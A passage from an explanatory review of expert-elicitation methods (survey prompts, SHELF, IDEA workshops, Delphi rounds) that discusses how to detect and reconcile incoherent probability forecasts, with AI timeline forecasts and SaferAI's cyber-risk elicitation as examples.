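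*The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* (Ghassim, 2025) tested a typical soft check on a much larger scale, with 32,319 respondents in ten countries. Half of the respondents saw a prompt to confirm that they wanted to continue without answering whenever they tried to skip a question. The other half saw no prompt.

Few people skipped questions in the first place, with a median of 2.7% across the six questions. The message reduced skipping by about a fifth on four of them and had no clear effect on the other two. It worked better when the form didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer, reducing skipping by 10% to 47%, depending on the question.

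Ghassim checked the quality of the extra answers using a question about where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The share of correct answers was about the same with and without the message. He takes this as evidence that the message doesn't harm quality, but the test is too weak to show that. The message added answers from less than 1% of respondents, so even if all of them had guessed, the overall share of correct answers would have changed by less than one percentage point. A change that small is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

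His list of ways a prompt might work is also useful for reconciliation requests. A message can remind people of something they overlooked, show them that the researchers care about their answers, or teach them what the researchers expect. It can also make them feel watched, or make careless answers take more time. A reminder that leads an expert to correct a typing error improves the data, while feeling watched may lead him to replace an honest forecast with a worse one, and researchers can't tell these revisions apart in the data.

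Zhang and Conrad (2018), in *Intervening to Reduce Satisficing Behaviors in Web Surveys*, found that prompts could make people answer more carefully instead of satisficing, or doing just enough to get through the survey. But the prompts also risked pushing people toward socially desirable answers. Among AI researchers, such an answer might be a forecast that sounds neither alarmist nor complacent.

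These prompts respond to how people fill in the form and don't tell them that two of their answers conflict. A message about a contradiction is more specific, so it should be better at finding misreadings, but it also hints more strongly at what to change.

Offering an explanation may carry less of this risk. The Institute for Social Research summarizes an experiment in which a web survey clarified its questions, sometimes without being asked, when people took too long to answer. Respondents took longer but preferred being able to ask for clarification. An AI survey could offer definitions of HLMI and FAOL in the same way, before respondents have given an answer they might feel they have to defend.

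### Probabilities in household surveys

In surveys that ask the general public for probabilities, the wording of the question can determine which mistakes are possible. If a household survey asks for the chance that inflation will be above 2% and then the chance that it will be above 4%, people can contradict themselves by giving the second a higher probability, and the form can flag this only afterwards.

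The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations instead asks how likely inflation is to fall within each of several ranges. If someone gives 20% to the range from 2% to 4% and 10% to everything above 4%, the chance of inflation above 2% is 30%. As long as no one enters a negative number, the chance of passing a higher threshold can't exceed the chance of passing a lower one. The only other requirement is that the numbers add up to 100%, and a form can show a running total so that people see a wrong sum before they submit.

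An AI survey could ask about timelines this way, with separate probabilities for the next ten years, the ten years after that, and so on. The 206 people in the 2023 AI Impacts survey whose probabilities fell over time couldn't have made that mistake, and dividing 100% among the periods, which some respondents wrongly did, would have been correct. But someone whose numbers add up to 90% can add the missing 10% to any period, and the total will look correct. The ranges may also suggest which dates the researchers consider plausible.

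Choice experiments provide some evidence on whether people correct out-of-order answers when shown the conflict. Researchers often use a "price list", in which people choose between a lottery and each of a series of rising cash amounts. Someone who takes $4 instead of the lottery should also take $5, so a consistent person switches from the lottery to cash only once. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that many participants who had switched back and forth fixed their answers once they saw the conflict. They suggest that a form allowing only one switch might help people express what they want. This supports a hard check on the order of percentiles, where the rule is just as simple.

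### Fatigue and dropout

Each request to resolve a conflict takes effort, and people seem to lose patience with repeated requests. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants got six requests on average and up to 22. They left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version, participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of letting a rule decide. They selected more rules and so faced more requests, and the share of conflicts they left in place rose from 33% to 65%.

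An unrevised answer late in a long list may therefore mean only that the person was tired. With 120 forecasts per expert, as in the economic survey, a team could send more requests for revision than people will read carefully. It would do better to ask only about the two or three contradictions that matter most for the results.

There is less evidence that requests to reconsider drive people away. Of the 275 students whom Benjamin and colleagues invited back, 86% came, even though they had spent more than an hour in the first session and had many of their choices questioned. But the students received $40.25 per session, and no comparison group did the survey without the reconsideration stage, so the requests may still have put some people off.

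*Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, reviews surveys that follow older people for years. It lists burden, frequent rounds and a weak bond between participants and the study among the features associated with dropout. A reconciliation request could weaken that bond by adding work, or strengthen it by showing that someone has read the answers. A panel such as LEAP could test the effect on dropout by sending requests to a random half of the experts with contradictory forecasts and comparing how many in each half return for the next survey.

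### Are revised forecasts truer?

In these experiments, the evidence that revision removes mistakes is stronger for simple rules. With harder rules, people revised less often and their revisions were less informative. If an expert changes a forecast because the percentiles were in the wrong order, the new forecast is probably closer to what the expert meant. This is much less clear when the expert changes a forecast after a message about scenario probabilities.

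The case for correcting contradictions is stronger for forecasts than for choices. A person can reasonably reject the sure-thing principle, because it is a claim about what they should want, but nobody can reasonably think that a robot is more likely to arrive by 2028 than by 2030. Experts can still dispute whether two questions are linked, as with HLMI and FAOL, so a request to reconcile answers should let them reject the link, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck let people drop a rule.

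Other differences make the revised answers less trustworthy. Students choosing between lotteries know the prizes and the odds, but an expert asked about economic growth in 2050 may have no settled view and may form one on the spot. That makes the expert more likely to be swayed by whatever the message suggests. Two conflicting answers may then reflect the expert's uncertainty fairly accurately, and a single revised number would hide it.

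It is hard to predict whether experts would be more or less compliant than students. They have stronger opinions and more reason to defend them, but an error in probability may also embarrass them more. The one early study of experienced decision-makers doesn't settle this. In 1968, MacCrimmon discussed several rules of choice with business executives for about half an hour each. Most of their choices followed the rules from the start or after the discussion, but Benjamin and colleagues note that later researchers worried he had unintentionally steered the executives.

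These experiments can't show whether revision makes forecasts more accurate, because no outcome can prove a choice between gambles right. Revision can also make a forecast worse. Nora could fix her laundry forecasts (50% by 2028 and 25% by 2030) by raising the second number to 50%, but if the robot came after 2030, her penalty would rise from 0.31 to 0.50. Swapping the two numbers instead would lower her penalty if the robot arrived between the two dates and leave it unchanged otherwise.

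A survey team could test whether pointing out contradictions makes forecasts more accurate by using questions that resolve within a year. It would randomly assign experts with contradictory answers to three groups. The first would be asked to reconcile their answers, the second would simply be invited to review them, and the third would not be contacted. If the first group's revised forecasts score better than the second group's, pointing out the contradiction has helped. Until someone runs such a test, survey teams should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones and ask experts why they changed them.

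## Interviews and workshops that show experts what their numbers imply

Conversations are better than web forms for finding out why an expert gave an answer. In a facilitated elicitation, a facilitator takes one or more experts through a forecast, questions their numbers and shows them what those numbers imply. Nuclear regulators have long used expert elicitation to estimate risks they have little data on, and at least two teams have tried versions of it on AI.

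### Three percentiles and a curve

One of the main methods is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. O'Hagan (2019) sets out the steps in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

Suppose a facilitator interviews Nora at the end of 2026 about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The facilitator first asks for a range so wide that she would be very surprised if the date fell outside it. Nora answers 2030 to 2150. The facilitator then asks her to imagine reading that HLMI arrived in 2029. If she would take the report seriously instead of assuming it was a mistake, her range is too narrow.

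Next, she names 2042 as the date that HLMI is equally likely to arrive before or after, which makes it her 50th percentile. She splits the periods before and after 2042 in the same way, which gives 2034 as her 25th percentile and 2058 as her 75th.

The facilitator doesn't suggest any dates, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people in his training courses. He asked them how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims, and how likely it was that they had more than 8 million. People who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average for both. A fixed-years question in an AI survey also shows people a number before they have thought of their own.

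SHELF avoids very high and low percentiles because people have trouble with small probabilities. O'Hagan asked a class how long a taxi ride might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident it wouldn't exceed, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

Software now fits a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve often used for waiting times, to Nora's answers. The curve passes through all three of her dates, which are 8, 16 and 32 years away. Under this curve, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2 / 0.674 = 1.03. The end of 2030 is four years away, which is ln(16/4) / 1.03 = 1.35 standard deviations below the middle, so the curve implies a 9% chance of HLMI by then.

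Nora is surprised, because she would have said 3%. The facilitator asks what would have to happen for HLMI to arrive that soon, and whether her other dates still look right. She decides that she gave too much weight to a recent breakthrough. She moves her 25th percentile to 2036 and her median to 2044, and leaves the 75th at 2058. The new curve implies a 4% chance by 2030, and she accepts it.

### When the surprise comes from the curve

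Nora's first three dates didn't actually imply 9%. They gave HLMI a 25% chance by 2034 but didn't divide this among the years before then, so any chance from 0% to 25% by 2030 would have been coherent. The 9% came from the software's choice of curve, and other curves fit about as well:

| Curve | Fit to her first three dates | Chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, starting at the end of 2026 | Exact | 9% |
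| Probability spread evenly between neighboring dates | Exact | 12.5% |
| Lognormal, starting at the end of 2029 | Within a year | 3% |

Hanea, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, points out that fitting a standard curve adds information the expert didn't provide. The last curve in the table starts where Nora's plausible range starts and gives the 3% she had in mind. If she moved her dates only to get rid of the 9%, she replaced a good description of her view with a worse one.

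A careful facilitator therefore shows several curves. The SHELF software makes this easy because, according to Oakley's notes in its code, it gives feedback to a single expert for every suitable type of curve. But each curve has its own unintended implications. The last one in the table, for example, gives HLMI no chance before 2030, which Nora may find too strict.

In July 2014, O'Hagan ran a workshop for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts forecast how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They rejected the first probability curve because it was symmetrical and their view was not. O'Hagan pointed out that the next, a lognormal curve starting at −2%, ruled out any fall of more than 2%. The experts thought this might be unrealistic but was close enough.

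Some feedback does reveal contradictions. When several quantities are related, a facilitator using SHELF can ask how likely each pair is to both fall above or both fall below the expert's medians. Suppose Nora says there is a 90% chance that HLMI and FAOL (full automation of labor) will both arrive before her medians or both arrive after them. She also says 90% for FAOL and the automation of AI research, but only 50% for HLMI and AI research. The last number has to be at least 80%, because HLMI and AI research can be on opposite sides only if one of the other pairs is too, and each of those pairs has a 10% chance of that. O'Hagan says it is the facilitator's job to help experts reconcile such answers.

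### Agreeing on a number, or not

When several experts take part, the facilitator reveals their private judgments and asks them to explain the differences. The group then agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to adopt this view personally, and O'Hagan reports that his groups have always agreed on such a view.

A workshop can still produce a puzzling result. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a 20% chance that the illness rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts gave reasons when he questioned this, but that he failed to record them.

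Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a protocol whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first study the question alone and make a private estimate. They then see the group's estimates, discuss the differences with a facilitator and make a second private estimate. The experts don't have to agree, and the team combines their second estimates mathematically. IDEA relies on the discussion between experts, whereas Delphi surveys usually keep participants apart.

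For each quantity, experts usually give their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value is within that range. A discussion is meant to help them clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. It may also reveal that an expert's answers conflict, but the protocol has no step for checking this.

### SaferAI's two-hour workshop

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization concerned with managing AI risks, used IDEA to turn AI test results into risk estimates in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They gave experts a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company, and asked about one step, creating and deploying the malware. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI.

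The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if their AI model could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 7.5 minutes to read, estimate and write a reason, 5 minutes to see and discuss the others' answers, and 2.5 minutes to revise.

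Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts and offered $200 to those who could accept it. Eleven agreed to come, but two dropped out beforehand and two more left after an hour. The team later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so the answers about the three hardest tasks came from only five people. The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

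### Closer together, but only within groups

The experts worked in two separate groups, so readers can see what effect the discussions had. The averages below come from Murray and colleagues' published individual answers. Group A had four people for the first two tasks and three for the rest, while Group B had three and then two.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Group A, first → second estimate | Group B, first → second estimate | Gap between groups, in points |
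|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 30.0% → 28.3% | 41.8% → 27.0% | 11.8 → 1.3 |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 43.0% → 41.5% | 27.4% → 27.7% | 15.6 → 13.8 |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| Frog WAF (5.5 hours) | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

Within each group, the second estimates were closer together for every task, except where Group B already agreed. On the fourth task, for example, Group A's answers ran from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. But the gap between the groups grew for the two hardest tasks. If the discussions had mainly brought out facts that any expert would accept, the groups should have moved toward each other.

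Instead, each group settled on its own argument. Group A thought an AI that could solve such hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought neat puzzles reveal little about the messy work of a real attack. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on its realism. By the last task, participants had already been through four rounds of discussion before giving even their first "private" estimates.

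After the discussion, one expert in Group B lowered their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, which probably corrected a mistake. Experts revised 19 of their 29 answers, but only four by more than five percentage points.

The same data allow a test of coherence. Murray and colleagues assumed that an AI able to solve a harder task can also solve the easier ones. A more capable AI shouldn't make the criminals less likely to succeed, so each expert's estimates should never fall from one task to the next. For three of the seven experts, they did:

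| Expert | Where the estimate fell | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Network Tools to Unbreakable | 55% → 40% | 45% → 40% |
| 3 | From Network Tools to Unbreakable | 35% → 30% | 35% → 32% |
| 6 | From It Has Begun to Network Tools | 75% → 25.1% | 30% → 28% |

All three reversals became smaller after discussion, but none disappeared. This is consistent with experts moving toward their colleagues' numbers without comparing their own answers across tasks. Murray and colleagues don't describe asking anyone about a reversal.

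Expert 1 might have had a good reply, having written that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that an AI able to solve the previous task might be more useful to criminals. These comments conflict with the assumption that the tasks were in order of difficulty. As with HLMI and FAOL, the apparent contradiction may be a disagreement with the survey team about how the questions relate.

The experts also found the scenario vague. They asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task only because the tasks got harder, which would make their answers look more coherent without more thought.

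### Fifty estimates each

SaferAI's next study gave experts much more time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made two rounds of estimates on their own schedule over weeks or months, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single type of ransomware attack and give a range, a confidence level and a reason for each.

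The question was also clearer because "can solve" now meant succeeding more than nine times out of ten (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Experts also got practice questions and advice on forecasting. They still differed widely in how confident they were, and disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

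The team fitted curves to the answers and combined them in a computer model, but neither paper describes showing the results to the experts for approval. SHELF-style feedback would have been useful here because the model multiplies the probabilities of all the steps an attack requires. An expert who gives each of five steps a 70% chance implies a 17% chance that the whole attack succeeds, and could find that total much too low while still thinking the estimate for each step is reasonable.

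One small test suggests that experts don't accept whatever numbers they see. The team falsified three of 12 probabilities for attacks without AI, along with the reasons given for those three, and sent all 12 to a reviewer. He disputed all three false ones. But the test involved only one person, and he was checking someone else's numbers rather than the consequences of his own.

### The OECD's computer scientists

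In a 2016 pilot, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used group discussion to judge what AI could do at the time. It asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe a two-day meeting that covered 113 questions in a chapter on the project's methods. The experts answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each question, assuming that a team had a year and $1 million to adapt existing technology. They judged AI to be similar to adults at Level 2 of the test. The OECD notes that more than half of adults are at or below that level.

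For the 2021 follow-up, the experts rated the questions in an online survey, received feedback on the group's results and discussed them in a three-hour online meeting. OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that, by their ratings, AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

After the meeting, the team invited the experts to revise their ratings. Nobody did, although Baret and colleagues write that experts often said during the meeting how they would now answer differently. The numeracy ratings still showed disagreement even though the experts broadly agreed in conversation and in their written reasons, so the recorded numbers had become a poor measure of what they thought. Later OECD studies dropped the option to revise.

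SaferAI's experts probably revised more because they did so on the spot, one task at a time, whereas the OECD asked people to return to a long questionnaire after they had already explained their answers.

The OECD could also have checked answers for coherence over time, since AI should still be able to answer in five years any question it can answer today. Baret and colleagues don't mention such a check, but they do describe what the experts found hard. Some rated AI's ability to answer these particular questions, while others imagined a system with the broader skill behind them. Some considered the $1 million budget unrealistic. Language specialists didn't always know what AI could do with images. Later studies gave experts sample questions and a description of the test, which reduced the confusion, but the experts' ratings still didn't agree. The project then shifted its focus from expert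 ratings to existing AI benchmarks.

### What facilitation costs

Facilitated workshops produce few forecasts for the time they take. O'Hagan's 2014 workshop took five experts a full day, including a morning of training, practice and reviewing evidence, to produce three forecasts. Each participant in the 2026 economic survey made 120 forecasts in about the same time. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) points out that conservation projects can rarely pay for a trained facilitator or a face-to-face meeting.

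O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts for SHELF. That may be enough to cover the main arguments, but not to measure how common each view is among AI researchers. Larger groups are hard to recruit. The OECD contacted 170 experts about rating a school science test, and 18 completed the survey. Among those who had shown interest, more than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

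Confident or senior people can dominate a discussion, and O'Hagan warns that groups may avoid ideas that some members would dislike. He advises against inviting people to a SHELF workshop if they hold their opinions too firmly or would defer to another participant, and suggests that they submit their views in writing instead. Leaving them out makes consensus easier, but it could exclude the people with the most unusual AI forecasts. IDEA's private second estimates reduce the pressure to conform, though the SaferAI results suggest that a group can still pull its members in one direction.

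The facilitator of a SHELF workshop also has influence, because they decide which numbers to challenge, which curves to show and when to end the discussion. A facilitator who thinks HLMI by 2030 is absurd may question Nora's 9% and let another expert's 0.1% pass. Unusual-answer flags can cause the same one-sided correction, but it is harder to detect in a workshop because the facilitator's choices aren't written down in advance.

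It isn't clear how much skill a facilitator needs. The SHELF website says that an untrained person who follows the instructions carefully should manage, but O'Hagan's article says a workshop needs a facilitator with expertise in elicitation. He also says nobody knows which of the leading methods is most accurate, because a proper comparison would take many experts and many questions with known outcomes.

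### What an online survey could automate

Software can already do much of the arithmetic. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan describes a free online tool, MATCH, that redraws the fitted curve whenever the user changes a percentile. A survey could do the same and list a few implied probabilities next to the chart. AI Impacts already fits a curve to each person's answers, so it would mainly have to display that curve.

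The form should ask Nora for three percentiles, and then for her own probability by 2030, before showing her any implied probabilities. If she sees 9% for 2030 first, she may adopt that number. An answer above 25% would contradict her 25th percentile of 2034, and the form could flag this. An answer of 3% would be coherent, and the software could use it to choose a better curve. Nora would then see the implied probabilities for other years, preferably from more than one curve.

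A form could also ask for the plausible range first, then ask people to imagine an arrival date just outside it. It could also multiply the probabilities of successive steps. In SaferAI's workshop, a form could have detected the falling estimates immediately and asked those experts whether they disagreed with the order of the tasks.

Another option is to ask people to divide 100% among periods, which makes some contradictions impossible, but the choice of periods may affect their answers. O'Hagan asked a class to divide probability among ranges for China's medal total at the next Summer Olympics. People gave an average of 7.7% to "less than 60" when it was one range, and 10.4% when he split it in two. The sample was small, but other experiments have also found that people tend to spread probability evenly over the ranges they are given.

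It is much harder to automate a facilitator's ability to notice that someone has misunderstood the task. The European Food Safety Authority learned this when it first tried to collect probability judgments remotely. It emailed detailed instructions to its experts, and their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not understood them. This led to an online training course that experts can take before forecasting.

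## Delphi rounds: from RAND in 1964 to AI panels of the 2020s

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's responses. Unlike participants in an IDEA workshop, they never talk to each other, so a senior colleague can't win them over by force of personality.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with close ties to the US military, developed the Delphi method. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used it to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Its six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space travel, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and the rest included the science fiction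 writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

### Four questionnaires

Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, members of the science panel named inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years, but made no forecasts. Gordon and Helmer turned the replies into a list of 49 possible breakthroughs.

In the second round, the experts divided 100% probability among several periods for each breakthrough. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the breakthrough a 50% chance, then took the median and quartiles of those years. The quartiles therefore describe how much the experts disagreed with each other, not how uncertain any one of them was.

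For ten of the 49 items, the answers were already fairly close. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer announced the majority view on these and invited anyone who disagreed to say why. They picked 17 other items for further study. For each of these, the experts named the years by which they thought it had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening, and those with unusually early or late 50% dates gave a reason.

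The fourth questionnaire showed the majority's date next to the minority's reasons, and the experts answered again. For example, most of the panel expected chemists to be able to correct some hereditary defects by 2000. The minority objected that this would mean treating embryos, which doctors couldn't reach until someone had learned to grow them outside the womb.

### Why the answers moved

Gordon and Helmer give the successive results for a few items. The years are panel medians, with the quartiles in brackets:

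| Item | First dates | Second dates | Third dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical correction of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | about 2030 (upper quartile "never") | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

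The quartiles moved closer together on most of the repeated questions. The final gap between them was typically five eighths (62.5%) of the original. The automation panel converged least, with a final gap of 73% of the original.

The questions changed between rounds, so the forecasts may have moved without the experts persuading each other or changing their minds about computers. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. They then asked instead for the date of a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median moved 35 years earlier. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" only meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and the median moved another five years. They present the item as an example of what clearer wording can do,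 though they say they can't point to a general pattern of success.

The science panel's answer format also changed. The first dates came from percentages that the experts had assigned to periods, while the later dates were years they named directly. In the AI Impacts surveys, a similar difference in format shifted the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years. The two science items in the table moved in opposite directions, so the format can't explain all of the movement, but it may explain some of it.

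The panels also changed from round to round. Of everyone who took part in the automation panel, 15% answered all four questionnaires and 42% answered only one. Dropout alone can make the answers converge. If five experts say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2080 and "never", and the last two leave, the remaining answers span ten years even though nobody has revised a forecast.

### A conflict that appeared in the last round

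The weapons panel gave conditional forecasts, much like those in the 2026 economic survey. In the third round, its members estimated when each weapon would be ready if current policy continued and if the government started a crash program. In the fourth, they gave an unconditional date that accounted for how likely they thought a crash program was.

For a few weapons, the median unconditional date was later than both conditional medians. If current policy and a crash program were the only possibilities, this would break the rule behind flag 2 in the economic survey, that a person's unconditional median must lie between their scenario medians. But these were group medians from a changing panel, so they don't prove that any individual was incoherent.

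Gordon and Helmer suggest that the experts might have changed their minds between rounds or, more probably, had read the conditional questions as assuming that someone had already decided to build the weapon. That reading left a third possibility, that nobody would decide to build it, so a later unconditional date made sense.

Asking the respondents concerned could have settled which explanation was right, but the conflict became visible only when the fourth and final round of questionnaires came back.

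### Five hours from AI researchers

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reported an early Delphi study devoted to AI in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They asked experts when prototypes of various AI products would exist, when commercial versions would follow, and whether possible applications were feasible and desirable. A company can't sell a product before anyone has built a prototype, so an expert's commercial date should never be earlier than their prototype date.

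The team described its experience in a magazine article the following year (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974, *Intelligent machines are on the way*). The three rounds took each expert about five hours, which most could hardly spare. Some disagreed with part or all of the approach but didn't think revising the questionnaire was worth the effort, so they filled it in half-heartedly. Dropout figures don't include these people, who probably wouldn't have read a message about conflicting answers carefully either.

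Gordon and Helmer had suggested letting panelists rate their own competence on each question, so that researchers could rely more on the people who knew most. Firschein and colleagues tried this and found that experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most people ended up as "moderately expert". Firschein's team tried to correct for this but doubted that anyone could fully solve the problem.

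They also recommended interviewing the experts in person after a round, because people make comments in conversation that they wouldn't write down. A facilitator has the same advantage over a web form.

### Different from the group or inconsistent with yourself

After a Delphi round, participants can see where they differ from others, but the team needs to add a separate check to show them where they contradict themselves. Gordon and Helmer used each person's answers in calculations, but they don't describe showing anyone conflicts between their own answers.

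If Nora's dates of 2043 for HLMI and 2093 for FAOL are the panel's medians, nobody asks for her reasons. If her colleague Omar answers 2043 for both, his forecasts are coherent, but the team asks him to explain his FAOL date because it is fifty years earlier than the median. If he gives in and moves it to 2080, the panel is closer to agreement, but his forecasts now contradict each other in the same way as Nora's.

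Looking at correlations doesn't solve this. *The Delphi Method*, a 1975 handbook edited by Linstone and Turoff, includes a chapter by Chester Jones with a section on correlation between questions. Correlation shows whether people who give late dates for one event also give late dates for another. But if everyone put FAOL exactly fifty years after HLMI, the two sets of dates would be perfectly correlated even though every person's answers were incoherent.

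### How medians can break coherent forecasts

The median of several coherent forecasts can itself be incoherent. Suppose three experts forecast whether HLMI will arrive by 2040, and whether researchers will get there with today's methods (A) or need new ones (B). If HLMI arrives, it must come by exactly one of these routes.

| | A: with today's methods | B: with new methods | A or B: by either route |
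|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Second expert | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Third expert | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Because A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their probabilities. Each of the three experts' forecasts meets this requirement. The first two experts think HLMI is as likely as not but disagree about how it will come about, while the third doesn't expect it at all. The medians don't meet the requirement, since 0% plus 0% isn't 50%. Together, they imply an even chance that HLMI will arrive by 2040 but no chance that it will arrive through either of the only two routes.

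Such a person would lose 50 cents whether or not HLMI arrives by 2040. Given their forecasts, they should pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. They should also be willing to give away a ticket for each route that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by that route in time, because they consider both tickets worthless. If HLMI arrives by 2040, they collect $1 and owe $1. If it doesn't, no ticket pays.

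This can happen even if the experts move only partway toward the medians. Suppose each of them moves halfway toward the median on every question. The first expert now says 25%, 0% and 50%, the second says 0%, 25% and 50%, and the third says 0%, 0% and 25%. All three were coherent before the feedback and are now incoherent. Their answers are also closer together on every question, so a report on the survey would show growing agreement.

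A thoughtful expert might notice the problem if there were only three questions, all on one screen. It would be much harder to notice in a questionnaire with dozens of items, where the two routes might be on different pages.

Sending back averages instead of medians would prevent this problem. The averages here are about 17%, 17% and 33%, which add up correctly before rounding. Averages of coherent probabilities always do, because adding and averaging can be done in either order. But averages can still be inconsistent when some of the forecasts are conditional. Suppose one expert gives rapid AI progress a 90% chance, and gives mass unemployment a 90% chance if progress is rapid. That implies an 81% chance of both. Another expert says 10% and 10%, which implies a 1% chance of both. The averages are 50% for rapid progress, 50% for mass unemployment if progress is rapid, and 41% for both, but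 the first two averages imply a 25% chance of both.

Averages also don't work for many questions about dates. Several of the 1964 items had an upper quartile of "never", which can't be averaged with a year such as 1990.

If every expert's answers follow a simple order, the medians will too, as long as the same experts answer each question. For example, if every expert gives HLMI at least as high a probability by 2050 as by 2040, the median for 2050 can't be below the median for 2040. Gordon and Helmer considered encouraging experts to leave a question blank when they felt unsure. That might improve each forecast on its own, but the medians would then come from different groups of experts and could end up in an impossible order.

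Taking medians caused no visible inconsistency in the 1964 population forecasts. Gordon and Helmer used each expert's answers to calculate the world population he expected in each year, then took the median for each year. When they recalculated population from the panel's median growth rates, they got nearly the same curve.

The war panel estimated the chance of a major war, first as things stood and then if governments vigorously pursued the preventive measures the panelists favored. The panel's median for the next ten years was 75% lower in the second case, but when Gordon and Helmer calculated each panelist's own reduction, the median reduction was only 25%. Both figures are correct. If three people say 2%, 10% and 40%, and only the second changes his answer, to 1%, the group's median drops from 10% to 2%. A panelist who saw only the group medians could easily conclude that his colleagues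 had far more faith in these measures than they did.

### What another round can fix

Several rounds have a good chance of removing some inconsistencies, such as those that arise when panelists read a question differently. When answers are far apart, the team has a reason to re-examine the wording and can clarify it in the next questionnaire. If half of an AI panel counts only physical jobs under FAOL and the other half counts all work, the team will probably see this in the panelists' reasons. With a single-round survey, the team would have to guess, as AI Impacts still does about its 69-year gap.

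People may also notice typing errors. Someone who enters 2330 instead of 2030 will see that her forecast is three centuries later than everyone else's. But, as with the flags in the economic survey, she will probably not notice an error that moves her forecast closer to the median.

The most useful feedback for coherence is a reason that connects two questions, such as the minority's objection about embryos. An expert who accepts it has to estimate when doctors will be able to grow embryos outside the womb, and put gene correction no earlier than that. The objection doesn't seem to have convinced many people in 1964, since the median stayed at 2000.

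Gordon and Helmer saw a similar connection in the population forecasts. The population panel expected growth to level off without famine, but its members were unsure whether people would accept birth control, and they more or less assumed that further medical progress would lower the death rate. The automation panel didn't expect international agreements guaranteeing everyone a basic economic minimum until 2024. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the population forecast would have remained so optimistic if the experts had examined each other's reasons for another round or two.

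A Delphi team could add the missing comparison with little extra work. Before showing the group's answers, it could show each expert what their own answers imply and let them deal with any conflict. An expert who sees the group summary first already knows which of two contradictory answers is more popular, and may keep that one for the wrong reason. The team could also run the same checks after every round and report how many experts gave incoherent answers each time. That would show whether the group feedback was reducing incoherence or, as in the example with the two routes, increasing it.

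### Agreement and accuracy

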